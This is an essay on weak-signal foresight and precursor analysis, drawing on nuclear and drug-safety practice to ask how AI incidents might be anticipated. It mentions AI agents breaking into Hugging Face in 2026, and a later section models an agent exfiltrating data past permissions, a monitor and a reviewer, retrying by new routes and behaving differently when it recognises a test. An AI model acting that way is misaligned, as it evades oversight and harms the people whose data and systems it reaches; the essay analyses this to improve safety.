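# Weak signals as early warning of AI incidents

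## What weak signals and wild cards are, and how foresight scans for them

A weak signal is an early, incomplete and ambiguous piece of information that may point to a coming surprise. The term comes from 1970s strategic management and is now used in foresight, the study of possible futures to help with planning. Foresight practitioners pair it with the wild card, an event judged improbable beforehand that would have large effects. A scan is a planned, repeated search of chosen sources for weak signals, which practitioners then sort and interpret. Companies, governments and United Nations bodies run scans on subjects from public health to new technology.

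The idea also applies to artificial intelligence. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, as when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. AI systems leave stored records of what users asked and what the system did, and users, testers and journalists report things that went wrong. If serious incidents have small forerunners, some of them should appear in these records and reports before the harm occurs. It is an open question whether anyone can pick them out in time from such noisy and incomplete records, and foresight researchers have argued over the more general question for fifty years.

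### The oil shock and graded responses

In 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo and the price of crude oil rose steeply. According to *Compensating for perceptual filters in weak signal assessments* (van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub, 2019), this shock led people to look for ways to manage sudden, costly surprises. One of them was Ansoff, who had helped found the field of strategic management. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) begins with the fact that most of the firms caught by the petroleum crisis already had modern forecasting and planning systems. Observers had blamed the lack of such systems for earlier surprises, which had hit companies one by one since the early 1950s.

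The systems had not helped because forecasts of the period mostly extended past trends, which worked only until a trend broke. Strategic planning also needed fairly exact information, because a plan has to state what will happen, what the firm will do about it and what that will cost. Management can wait until the information is good enough to plan with, but then the crisis arrives first, or it can plan on vague information and end up with a plan too vague to carry out.

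The solution was to expand the response as knowledge grew. In *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*, Mankelwicz and Kitahara list the theory's five states of knowledge, from a bare sense of threat to an outcome that management can calculate. The table pairs these states with suitable responses. Its middle column is an invented illustration.

| What the firm knows | A power company that burns oil, before the embargo | What it can sensibly do |
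|---|---|---|
| A threat or opportunity exists | Fuel supply feels less safe than it did | Watch more closely; work out how far the firm depends on oil |
| Where the change comes from | Producer states want control of price and output | Keep watching; look for ways to depend less on one supplier |
| Roughly what the impact will be, how large and when | Deliveries could fall sharply within a year or two | Buy flexibility: boilers that burn oil or coal, shorter contracts |
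| Which responses are available | Engineers have costed conversion, stockpiling and rationing | Build the capabilities and begin to act |
| How the responses would turn out | Management can forecast the result of each option | Act directly, under an ordinary plan |

Mankelwicz and Kitahara place weak signals in the top two rows. The responses come in three grades, awareness, flexibility and direct action, each with an outward and an inward form. Awareness means watching the environment and auditing the firm's own strengths. Flexibility means cutting exposure to outside shocks and making the organisation easier to redirect. Direct action means building a capability and then using it. The early steps cost little and are easy to undo, so a firm can take them on evidence that would not justify a large investment. On this reading of the theory, managers often notice the signal but fail because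 they then search for too little further information, too late.

Ansoff (1980), in *Strategic issue management*, turned the idea into a procedure for handling issues in "real time", as they arise, and compared it with periodic planning. In a later version, staff first estimate each issue's impact and drop the minor ones. They then assess how strong the signal is and how urgent the issue is. If the issue can wait, they keep it under observation or add it to the next planning cycle. If it is urgent, they start a project at once, with full priority if the signal is strong and gradual commitment if it is weak.

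The scheme is neater than the material it is applied to. It came without an example of a firm that had used it, and nobody has a way to measure a signal's strength. Holopainen and Toivonen note in *Weak signals* that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition. Later definitions have multiplied without converging, which becomes a serious problem when anyone tries to test the theory.

### What stops a signal on its way to a decision

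Writers on weak signals describe three filters that can stop outside information from reaching an organisation or affecting its decisions, which Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) explain in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*. The surveillance filter consists of the organisation's sources, search methods and techniques of analysis. The organisation misses anything these don't cover. The mentality filter consists of what people believe. A signal that doesn't fit their existing picture of the business looks irrelevant or wrong, so they discard it in good faith. The power filter concerns who stands to lose. Managers whose importance a change would reduce, who usually represent the organisation's traditions, tend to neglect or delay the news of it.

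Ilmola and Kuusi describe any such filter by its width, meaning how many different types of signal it admits, and its depth, meaning how detailed an analysis of those signals it supports. They studied the trade-off inside a globally operating energy company in April and May 2004, during a search for new growth options. Employees submitted anonymous observations about recent changes in the business environment, and each respondent then received 40 of these at random and judged their relevance to the company's future. The researchers proposed that an open question widens the filter, that several successive steps of argument deepen it, and that group discussion deepens it but also narrows it. The last proposition is a concern because most organisations decide what to take seriously by discussing it in meetings. A wide filter also lets in more noise. Neither width nor depth measures whether the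 filter admitted the right signals.

The filters also suggest that a missed signal may have been inside the organisation for years, held by people who could not act on it. Ilmola and Kuusi draw on research into new technologies, where at first only a few champions respond to the early signs. Their colleagues criticise them, they struggle to get funding, and they often carry on without their managers' full knowledge until the technology's promise is clear and everyone joins in.

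Some managers seem to know about their own filters. Van Veen and colleagues interviewed 13 top managers of leading Dutch companies about a recent time when outside information had led to a change of direction. The managers put off judging a weak signal until they had discussed it with people unlike themselves, and some deliberately looked for signals that did not fit their picture of the world. However, everyone in the sample was successful. Without interviews at failing companies, we can't tell whether these habits explain the success, and the researchers ask whether the findings extend beyond outperformers.

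### Wild cards, black swans and slow changes

In 1992, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies and two partner organisations defined a wild card as a future development with a relatively low probability and a likely high impact. John Petersen's book *Out of the Blue* spread the term later in the decade with a catalogue of possible big surprises. Mendonca, Cunha and colleagues (2004) then connected wild cards with weak signals in *Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation*. They describe wild cards as sudden and unique incidents that can become turning points in a trend, and propose a two-part system for managing them. The first part is a method for weak signals, and the second, as the title suggests, is improvisation, the ability to act well without a plan.

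An organisation needs that ability because a wild card may have no weak signal at all. Foresight writers accept this, and some go further. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signal theory* (Venugopal, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reviews 116 papers, quotes the foresight writer Averil Horton, who argues that disruptive events are a normal part of a complex system and need no trigger. On that view, people who are always looking for weak signals will certainly be caught unawares. Others reply that complex systems are less chaotic than this implies. Feedback and a system's tendency to settle into certain states create some regularity that can be found, even where the same signal could lead to several outcomes. Neither side has data to settle the question, and the answer surely differs between kinds of event.

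A related concept is the black swan, which Nassim Nicholas Taleb's 2007 book *The Black Swan* defines as an event that lies outside ordinary expectations, has an extreme effect, and seems explicable once it has happened. A planning team can write down a wild card in advance, give it a rough probability and rehearse a response. It can't do this with a black swan because, by definition, the team hasn't anticipated it. An event that is a black swan to one group may be expected by another, just as Australia's black swans astonished Europeans but were familiar to Aboriginal Australians.

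Hiltunen (2006), in *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, reviewed the examples of wild cards in the literature and found that many were gradual changes that people had failed to notice. This is hopeful for early warning, because a slow change leaves traces while it is under way, and a better scan could in principle have caught it. For a sudden event, the realistic preparation may be a good emergency response.

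### How a scan runs

A scan starts with a choice of sources, and some evidence suggests this choice matters more than the tools. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* reports research on 118 companies, in which the most vigilant were more systematic in deciding where to look and how to explore. They first mapped where relevant signals might come from, often outside the areas they knew well, and then wrote questions to guide their limited attention. Venugopal's review covers scans of patents, journal abstracts, newspapers, policy documents, social media and expert opinion. It also covers less obvious sources: science fiction, the most extreme answers in expert surveys, and ideas that earlier exercises had discarded. The case for looking at the fringe goes back to the futurist Graham Molitor, who argued in the 1970s that changes in public policy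 begin with odd, isolated events, pass through specialists and campaigners, and reach the mainstream only near the end.

The next step is collection. People can collect items by reading or by answering a questionnaire, and software can extract text from a database and look for, say, rare keywords. Analysts then cluster the items, because a single item seldom means much but several that point the same way may. They interpret each cluster by asking what it might become, how likely and how bad that would be, and how soon it could happen. Finally, someone has to decide whether to drop the issue, keep watching it or spend money on it. In practice the order is less neat, and people often go back to collect more once a cluster interests them.

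The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Science Council, which represents scientific bodies worldwide, ran an unusually large and well-documented scan of this kind. It took 18 months, and the full analysis appeared in 2026. The scan centred on a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately over several rounds so that a group view can form without the pressure of a meeting. The organisers sent 6,000 invitations to scientists, civil-society workers, foresight practitioners and policy professionals. Between May and July 2023, 790 people in 132 countries replied, about 13 percent of those invited. Each could submit up to three early signs of change in free text, with evidence and a short justification. The survey produced about 1,200 distinct signs.

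Three teams of analysts independently coded the items and grouped them into 29 clusters. Their agreement reached 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In two workshops, 42 specialists then checked the clusters against four contrasting scenarios for 2050 to find gaps, which left 280 candidate signals. In a second survey round, 512 of the original respondents rated each candidate for likelihood, impact and time horizon. A candidate reached the shortlist if it ranked in the top quarter for impact and the top half for likelihood, or if five or more respondents had flagged it as a wild card. An expert panel picked the final 20, aiming for a balance of subjects and regions.

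The last stage asked how the 20 signals affect one another. In September 2024, 24 panel members scored every ordered pair, 380 in all, from −3 (the first signal strongly restricts the second) to +3 (it strongly promotes it). The analysts then added indirect effects. If *m*(*i*, *j*) is the panel's score for the influence of signal *i* on signal *j*, the total before rescaling is

*s*(*i*, *j*) = *m*(*i*, *j*) + Σₖ *m*(*i*, *k*) × *m*(*k*, *j*)

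where the sum runs over every signal *k* that could stand between the two. The panel judged, for example, that stronger local networks of resilience would moderately restrict the spread of uninsurable homes and farms, a score of −2. If uninsurability in turn promoted some third signal at +3, the path through it would contribute −6 to the influence of local resilience on that third signal. Adding up a signal's outgoing scores gives its influence on the whole network, and adding up its incoming scores gives its dependence.

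Policy decisions that ignore scientific evidence ranked as the most influential signal, strongly promoting eight others. Large-scale philanthropy that undermines democratic values ranked second. Eco-anxiety, or distress about the state of the environment, was the most dependent signal, with ten others strongly promoting it. Two of the 20 signals, autonomous weapons and the effect of AI on human agency, concern AI directly.

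The study carefully gathers and orders the worries of several hundred informed people, but it is incomplete as a test of weak signals because nobody checked any of the 20 against events. The analysts also reran the network calculation 10,000 times on resampled data, which shows how stable the ranking of hubs is given the panel's scores, but not whether the influences are real. The organisers acknowledge that the scoring is a snapshot, that it rests on subjective judgement, and that too few people from low-income countries took part.

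It is also unclear how weak these signals were. The published list rates 18 of the 20 as highly likely and the other two as possible, but only ten as high in novelty. It includes antibiotic resistance, which the World Health Organization had already named among the top ten threats to global health. The shortlisting rule helps explain this. It rewards candidates that many respondents already think likely, which is roughly the opposite of what defines a weak signal, and candidates could bypass it only through the wild-card route. A rule like this can let the mentality filter operate even in a very large survey.

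The entries are broad, too. An engineer could not use "AI-enabled technologies and human agency" to decide which system to inspect, though it may be a sensible item for a UN agency's agenda. To warn of an AI incident, a scan would have to cover particular systems and particular kinds of failure. The survey is still useful as a future test, because somebody could compare its forecasts with what happens. It recorded in advance a likelihood for each signal and a time horizon of two to three years, four to six, or seven or more.

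### Hindsight, interpretation and the missing tests

Scoring a list that predates the outcome matters because relevant evidence is easier to recognize once the outcome is known. Roberta Wohlstetter made the classic statement of this problem in a 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. American intelligence had many pieces of information that pointed to the attack, but it also had a great many that pointed elsewhere or nowhere, and nothing distinguished the true signals from the rest until the attack happened.

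Psychologists call the resulting illusion hindsight bias, the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was beforehand. A list of missed signals can also easily lead to blame. Venugopal cites the crisis researcher Christophe Roux-Dufort, who observes that such reconstructions imply that people who could have known and did nothing were culpably ignorant.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Make Sense of Weak Signals* gives a typical list of missed warnings from before the 2008 financial crisis. It asks why so many clever people missed the signs of collapse in subprime mortgages, the home loans made to borrowers with poor credit. In 2001 Edward Gramlich, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned about lenders who lured such borrowers into loans they could not afford. In 2002 Warren Buffett called derivatives financial weapons of mass destruction. In July 2006 the chief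 US economist of Goldman Sachs warned that house prices might fall outright the next year. These warnings were real, but such a list doesn't show how many comparable warnings, from equally eminent people in the same years, came to nothing. It also groups together signals of very different practical value. A bank that left the mortgage market because of the 2001 warning would have missed years of profitable business, while the hedge-fund manager John Paulson, who spotted overvalued credit markets in 2006, made 15 billion dollars the following year. Both signals were correct but called for different responses, which is close to Ansoff's own point.

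Counterfactual reasoning, which some foresight researchers recommend, can partly correct for hindsight. The analyst imagines that the same record led to a different outcome and asks whether the signal would still stand out. This is useful, though it relies on the imagination of someone who already knows the actual outcome.

Another objection is to the word "signal", which comes from communication engineering, where a sender puts a message into a noisy channel and a receiver recovers it. Pierre Rossel, a Swiss foresight researcher, pointed out that nobody is sending messages about the future. Observers pick out some fragment of the present and use their own assumptions to make it into a sign of something. On this view, "weak signal" is a metaphor whose worth depends on the results it helps to bring about. Ahlqvist and Uotila (2020) similarly complain in *Contextualising weak signals* that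 the usual picture, in which a signal grows from an embryo into a full-blown trend, leaves out the observer's context and position.

*Mental Models of the Environment Particular to Weak Signal Analysis* (van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub, 2018) treats weakness as a perception that varies with the person and the situation. A manager sees a well-developed trend as weak if they know little about it, and an ambiguous one as strong if they can match it to something familiar. The paper adds that earlier studies seldom checked whether their subjects saw the signals as weak. It also finds that definitions differ so much that researchers may have been measuring different things, in which case fifty years of findings can't be treated as one body of evidence.

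Venugopal gives the pragmatic answer that the context of a scan matters more than the philosophy, and that some signals are plain enough for anyone to see. The examples are the signs before Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and before the 2008 crisis, but both became plain to everyone only afterwards. A better reply to Rossel is that interpretation need not be arbitrary, because several people can read the same items separately and compare results, as the UNEP analysts did. Agreement between readers shows that a category is usable, but not that it predicts anything, and people with the same training will have the same blind spots.

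After reviewing the literature, Venugopal judges that nobody has verified the theory behind scanning beyond illustrative cases. The literature lacks a study that follows an organisation over time, from detecting a signal to acting on it and benefiting from that action. Retrospective tests do exist. The review lists more than twenty technical approaches to detection, most of them text mining, and researchers usually demonstrate them on material from a period whose outcome they already know. This makes it easy to find early traces of a technology that later succeeded. A fair test of prediction would freeze the data at some past date, keep every item the method flags, and count the failures along with the hits. Such a test would be laborious but would not require unusual methods, so its absence after so many papers counts against the field.

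Foresight writers most often cite Royal Dutch Shell as a success story. In the early 1970s its planners, including Pierre Wack, presented management with two scenarios for the price of oil, one of which included a dramatic rise. When that rise came in 1973, Shell was better prepared than its competitors. This case is stronger evidence than most because the scenarios were written before the event. However, it involves a single company, remembered because one of its scenarios came true, and the planners foresaw that the price might rise but not when. Building scenarios also differs from scanning, though a scan can supply the raw material.

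Software has not settled the question either. Venugopal followed two foresight exercises, one at a business school and one with students, and interviewed experts about machine-generated signals. Experts already knew most of what the software produced, while novices found it somewhat useful. The three filters remained and seemed, if anything, to grow stronger. Both exercises mainly used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that sorts documents into topics by the words that occur together. It is far cruder than current language models, so the findings are weak evidence of what those models can do.

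Defenders of weak signals can argue for using them without a record of successful prediction. *Preparation not prediction* (2026), an article on Ansoff's legacy, emphasizes being ready to detect and respond to change over trying to predict it. Graded responses make this readiness possible. If an early step costs *c*, the feared loss is *L*, the step would prevent a share *r* of that loss, and the signal has a probability *p* of being real, then the step is worth taking when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *c*. For a possible loss of $10 million and a step that would prevent half of it, spending $10,000 makes sense if the signal has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being real. Spending $1 million requires more than a 20 percent chance. A firm can therefore be right to take an inexpensive step in response to a signal that it thinks is probably not real.

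I would not want to dismiss this.

A cautious manager might reasonably say so on seeing these figures, but the argument has conditions. Watching alone prevents nothing, so *r* is zero unless the firm has a further step ready. The costs also add up over every signal the firm follows, and when real signals are rare, most of the money goes on false alarms, which are flagged signals that led to nothing. Nobody in this literature has measured *p*. The argument reasonably lowers the standard of proof for weak signals, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because the firm can always call its watching prudent if nothing happens. The dispute then depends on quantities that someone could measure, such as false alarms, costs and time.

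### Five questions for any claimed warning

Anyone who holds that a signal gave early warning of a failure, or could have given it, should be able to answer five questions.

1. What was the signal? The answer should point to a specific record that existed before the harm, in the words of the time, because later descriptions tend to borrow clarity from the outcome.
2. How long was the lead time, the interval between the first usable signal and the harm? "Usable" is the hard word here, since a fragment that nobody could have interpreted does not start the clock.
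3. How many similar signals led to nothing? This is Wohlstetter's question. It needs a denominator, the total amount of use or exposure against which to set the count, and the people who compile lists of missed warnings rarely supply one.
4. Who saw it? A signal that no one collected, one that an analyst read and dismissed, and one that a junior employee reported to an unwilling manager are failures of different filters, and more data would cure only the first.
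5. What response was available? If the only possible step was to shut down a valuable system on thin evidence, people had an understandable reason to wait. If a cheap and reversible step was open to them, they had much less of one.

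## Nuclear power: estimating how close a near miss came to an accident

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Most of the five questions have good answers for this accident, because another reactor from the same manufacturer had gone through the first steps of the same accident eighteen months earlier, and at least three people had since written down what could go wrong.

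### Davis-Besse, September 1977

In reactors like the one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a second supply of water boils and drives the turbine. On 24 September 1977, a false signal at Davis-Besse shut a valve on that second supply. The core's cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure. After opening nine times in quick succession, the relief valve stuck open, and cooling water began to escape. The shift supervisor that day was named Derivan. According to the introduction to his *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, the event began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did.

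The relief valve sits on top of the pressurizer, a tank with a cushion of steam that keeps the system at pressure. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held. But when the valve is stuck open, water can rise into the tank while the rest of the system drains. The Davis-Besse operators saw the level rise and cut back high-pressure injection, the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. About twenty minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve behind it. The reactor was running at 9 percent power and was not seriously damaged.

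At Three Mile Island the leak lasted more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They also cut the injection of cooling water from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, based on the pressurizer level. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if they had left the injection alone.

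In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's maker, Babcock & Wilcox, described this danger in a memo to the company's licensing manager, with copies to ten others. In the memo, reproduced in a staff report to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), Dunn wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. Dunn also proposed that operators stop high-pressure injection only when the low-pressure pumps had for ten minutes delivered more water than the high-pressure pumps could, or when pressure had returned to normal and the water was no hotter than usual.

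A month earlier, an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, had pointed out that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure, and the work reached both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Neither alerted the companies that ran the reactors.

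The signal had passed the surveillance filter, since the maker and the regulator had both investigated Davis-Besse. The mentality filter better explains what followed. Operators had learned to fear "going solid", which means filling the system completely with water and losing the steam cushion, and following Dunn's rule would have risked that. NRC reviewers gave most of their attention to breaks in large pipes, so a small leak that ended harmlessly looked unimportant. Yet a letter giving plant owners Dunn's two conditions would have been a clear example of an early step in a graded response. It would have taken almost no effort, and there were thirteen months in which to send it.

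The general risk was also known. The Reactor Safety Study of the mid-1970s had estimated how often various failures would combine into an accident. From those estimates, the commission calculated that an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had already run (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). But in 1978 the NRC had no way to compare the Davis-Besse event with the thousands of others that plants were reporting.

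### Turning an event report into a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started the Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979 to estimate how close near misses came to an accident. A precursor is an event that contains part of the causal sequence of a later accident, which in this programme means severe damage to a reactor core. Minarick and Kukielka (1982) reported the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*. They chose 529 of about 19,400 event reports for 1969 to 1979 for detailed review, counted 169 as precursors and ranked 52 of those as significant.

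This partly answers the question about similar signals that led to nothing. There were fifty-two significant events in eleven years, or about five a year, few enough for a regulator to write to every plant about each one. However, the analysts selected these events after Three Mile Island, when they knew much better what to look for.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the current procedure, which has three stages. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory first check each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system, and drop about 85 percent of the reports. An analyst then tries simple calculations with pessimistic assumptions, which are often enough to dismiss an event. For the remaining events, the analyst uses a risk model of the plant involved.

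The model contains event trees. Each tree starts with a disturbance and branches at every safety system according to whether the system works. Every branch has a probability, and each path ends in a safe state or in core damage. The analyst sets each failure that occurred to "true", which gives it a probability of one, allows for repairs the crew could have made, and recalculates the chance of core damage. Equipment that worked during the event keeps its ordinary chance of failing, because treating its success as certain would give every near miss a score of zero.

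If the event included a disturbance such as a reactor shutdown or a power loss, the analyst calculates the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given what happened. If equipment was broken but no disturbance occurred, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Either way, an event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 10⁻⁶, or one in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page labels a precursor important at 10⁻⁴ and significant at 10⁻³, and the agency includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress.

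This example uses invented numbers. A plant that loses outside power relies on two diesel generators, A and B, each of which fails 4 percent of the time. If both fail, the crew has a 5 percent chance of not restoring power before the core overheats. Outside power fails about 0.03 times a year, or a chance of 0.0025 in any 30 days.

| What happened | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails; both diesels start | 0.04 × 0.04 × 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
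| Power fails; A does not start | 1 × 0.04 × 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| A is broken for 30 days; power never fails | 0.0025 × (0.002 − 0.00008) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The same, but B is under repair for 5 of the 30 days | 25 days as above, plus 0.0004 × (0.05 − 0.00008) for the other 5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The failure of diesel A makes the power cut 25 times as dangerous, so it counts as a significant precursor. The NRC calculated the same figure, 2 × 10⁻³, for a real event at the Catawba plant in February 1996, when a storm cut outside power and one of two diesels supplied no electricity for almost two and a half hours. In the last row, the five days without either diesel contribute about five times as much risk as the other 25 days together. The programme's analysts therefore search a plant's other reports for faults that overlapped in time.

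The threshold for a disturbance can be higher than one in a million, because the event has to exceed the plant's own baseline, which its model gives for certain ordinary failures. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored 6 × 10⁻⁶ but did not count because the plant's baseline was 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

### What the programme has found

The NRC lists 57 significant precursors, of which 41 date from before 1980, 12 from the 1980s and four from later years. The list leaves out Three Mile Island because the core was actually damaged. The highest score, 0.4, is for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. A 1978 event at Rancho Seco, in which a failed power supply left operators with false instrument readings, scored 0.3.

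The Davis-Besse event of September 1977 scored only 10⁻³, the minimum for a significant precursor, and came near the bottom of the NRC's 1983 ranking. That December, testers at the same plant found that neither emergency feedwater pump would work properly, and this scored thirty times as high even though no disturbance occurred. The plant was at low power in September, which may partly explain the lower score. Another likely reason is that risk models dealt poorly with harmful actions by operators, such as cutting back the injection of cooling water, as they did in September and later at Three Mile Island. The score measures how close one plant came to disaster on one day, not how much other plants could learn from the event, and they could have learned a great deal from the one in September.

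Davis-Besse appears seven times, and its 2002 entry is the latest on the list. In 2001 the NRC was asking plants of this kind about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor's lid. The owner agreed to bring its next refuelling shutdown forward by six weeks, to 16 February 2002, and to put off maintenance on some emergency pumps until then. During the shutdown, workers found that boric acid in leaking coolant had corroded a cavity in the lid's steel. The analysts combined this with two other faults, a drain that debris could have clogged and emergency pumps that might have failed in long use, and arrived at an estimate of 6 × 10⁻³.

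It was the most serious precursor since 1991, but the calculation was possible only after someone had looked at the lid. The programme ranks known events and cannot find faults that nobody has noticed or reported. One of the ten precursors for 2024 had no event report and was counted because of an inspection finding.

*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, the lowest ten-year total so far. Two of them account for about 65 percent of the combined risk, so the number of near misses is a poor guide to the danger. Precursors involving diesel generators have become more frequent, and the 16 in the last three years equal the record. The long decline is probably real, although the NRC warns that methods have changed. Simplified calculations before 1992 may have exaggerated some early risks, while early screening criteria missed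 events that would count today.

### Criticism of the estimates

The most disputed number in the 1982 report was the overall frequency of severe core damage, which Minarick and Kukielka put at between 1.7 and 4.5 per thousand reactor-years. INPO, the nuclear industry's safety institute, reviewed the work that year and concluded that this estimate was thirty times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983), a memo by the head of NRC research, summarises the objections: the event trees were too general to reflect plants' actual equipment, operators got too little credit for improvising, and some of the chosen failures were not relevant.

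INPO's calculation was also biased, toward a lower estimate. It included additional reactor-years up to 1982 but not the precursors from those years, and it assumed that repairs made since Three Mile Island were already working. The 1982 report's error was therefore probably smaller than thirtyfold. According to the report's preface, the estimate might be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high, and about half of the estimate comes from Three Mile Island alone.

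Minogue conceded that results further along the event tree depend more on extrapolation and less on observation, which makes the frequency of core damage the least reliable output. The failure rate for one important cooling system was based on only eight events. The contractors lowered their range only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per thousand. Minogue's main defence was that the ranking of events held even if the absolute numbers did not.

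Later experience supports a lower accident rate for plants after 1979. The follow-up volume, *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, described 58 events from 1980 and 1981, and preliminary results for those years put the rate at about 0.25 accidents per thousand reactor-years. American plants have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident. Over that period, the low end of the first estimate would have implied about seven accidents, and the 1980–81 figure about one. This can't show that the first estimate was wrong for the 1970s, because the plants changed after 1979, partly in response to the events that estimate was based on.

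### The same calculation for an AI agent

The programme can estimate the chance of an accident that has happened only once in its records because most of its information comes from other sources. Engineers know how the plant is connected, technicians test the diesels every month, and power cuts are common enough to count. The causal model combines this information to estimate how close an event such as the stuck valve of September 1977 came to an accident.

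Parts of such a model exist for AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. A company knows which permissions it gave an agent, which automatic checks the agent's actions must pass, and which actions need a person's approval. It could use this information to draw an event tree. Suppose an agent tries to send private data outside the company. The permission settings wrongly allow this 2 percent of the time, a monitoring program misses 10 percent of such attempts, and a human reviewer fails to stop half of those the monitor misses. The chance of a leak is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in a thousand. If an engineer discovers that the permission restrictions were switched off last week, the first factor becomes 1 and the chance rises to one in twenty.

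These numbers are also invented, but a company could measure some of them. It can test a monitor on thousands of staged attempts in an afternoon, far more often than a nuclear plant starts its diesel generators. It is harder to determine whether multiplying the numbers is valid.

One of the estimate's assumptions is that the safeguards fail independently. If the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags, the reviewer catches nothing that the monitor misses, so the last factor is one instead of a half and the risk doubles. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may also have the same blind spots. In nuclear plants, a single cause has disabled several safeguards at once. At Kewaunee in 1975, resin beads leaked into a water tank and clogged the strainers of all three emergency feedwater pumps, so three pumps gave little more protection than one. At Salem in 1983, both automatic shutdown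 breakers jammed for the same mechanical reason. Minogue noted that the models of the time could not capture shared causes like these. Nuclear analysts have decades of such cases to learn from, while AI companies replace their systems every few months.

Adaptation is a worse problem. Unlike a diesel generator, an agent that is blocked by safeguards but left running may try again by a different route. If each attempt has a one-in-twenty chance of success, twenty independent attempts give a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95²⁰). A capable agent could improve those odds by learning from each blocked attempt. It might also behave differently if it recognised a test, which would make the measured failure rates misleading. The nuclear programme offers little help here because it excludes security-related reports, and so doesn't cover deliberate attackers, who are the closest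 thing a power plant has to an opponent that adapts.

An event tree also covers only the paths someone thought to draw. Most of the NRC's plant models still leave out fires that start inside the plant, even though such a fire produced the highest score on the list. Analysts have to estimate that risk separately. A reactor at least has one agreed outcome to avoid and a fixed set of pipes and cables whose failure could cause it. An AI agent with a web browser and a programming tool can do harm in ways its developers have not listed.

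A precise probability for an AI near miss would therefore mean little at present. Ranking near misses is more realistic, as it was for the NRC in 1983. To judge an alert such as OpenAI's in June 2026, the month before its agents broke into Hugging Face, an analyst could ask which safeguards had failed, for how long, what else was not working at the time, and how many independent barriers were left. Companies could record these facts for every near miss without agreeing on a probability. They would also need to tell everyone else who runs a similar system, which the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox failed to do in 1978.

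## Drug safety: finding hazards in incomplete reports

Nobody can draw an event tree for the human body, so drug regulators look for hazards without a full causal model. They collect reports of things that went wrong and search them for patterns. People who study AI failures are in a similar position, and regulators have used this method long enough to measure how well it works.

### Why regulators collect suspicions

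Trials before a drug's approval are usually too small to reveal rare reactions. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 5,000 people has a 61 percent chance of having no cases. If one case turns up, the researchers can't tell it from a coincidence. The reaction becomes visible only when far more people take the drug, and then someone has to notice it and tell the regulator.

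The UK does this through the Yellow Card scheme, which dates from 1964 and is run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Doctors, pharmacists and patients report voluntarily, while drug companies are legally required to report serious reactions. Alison Cave, the agency's chief safety officer, writes in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* that it usually receives about 60,000 reports a year, and the MHRA counts more than 1.3 million since the scheme began. According to the MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, reporters need only suspect that a drug caused the reaction, which in foresight terms keeps the surveillance filter very wide.

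Drug safety reports contain a lot of noise, since people who take medicines also fall ill for other reasons. Nobody can calculate a reaction rate from the reports either, because the denominator is missing. The MHRA's *FOI 23/426* (2023), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, explains that the agency has little information on how many people took a drug without a reaction.

Reporting is also incomplete, especially for some drugs. *Visual Impairment Owing to Adverse Drug Reaction* followed British patients who had lost sight because of a medicine. Of 17 permanent cases, only seven had definitely reached the Yellow Card scheme. Doctors had reported both cases they attributed to the heart drug amiodarone and both they attributed to quinine, but only one of the seven they attributed to the tuberculosis drug ethambutol. Comparing these drugs by their Yellow Cards would therefore badly underestimate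 the harm from ethambutol.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Disproportionality analysis works around the missing denominator by measuring what share of a drug's reports concern a particular reaction and testing whether that share is unusual. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed a simple version on the Yellow Card database in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. It needs only four counts, which are invented in the example below.

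| | Liver failure | Any other reaction | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 6 | *b* = 194 | 200 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 998 | *d* = 98,802 | 99,800 |

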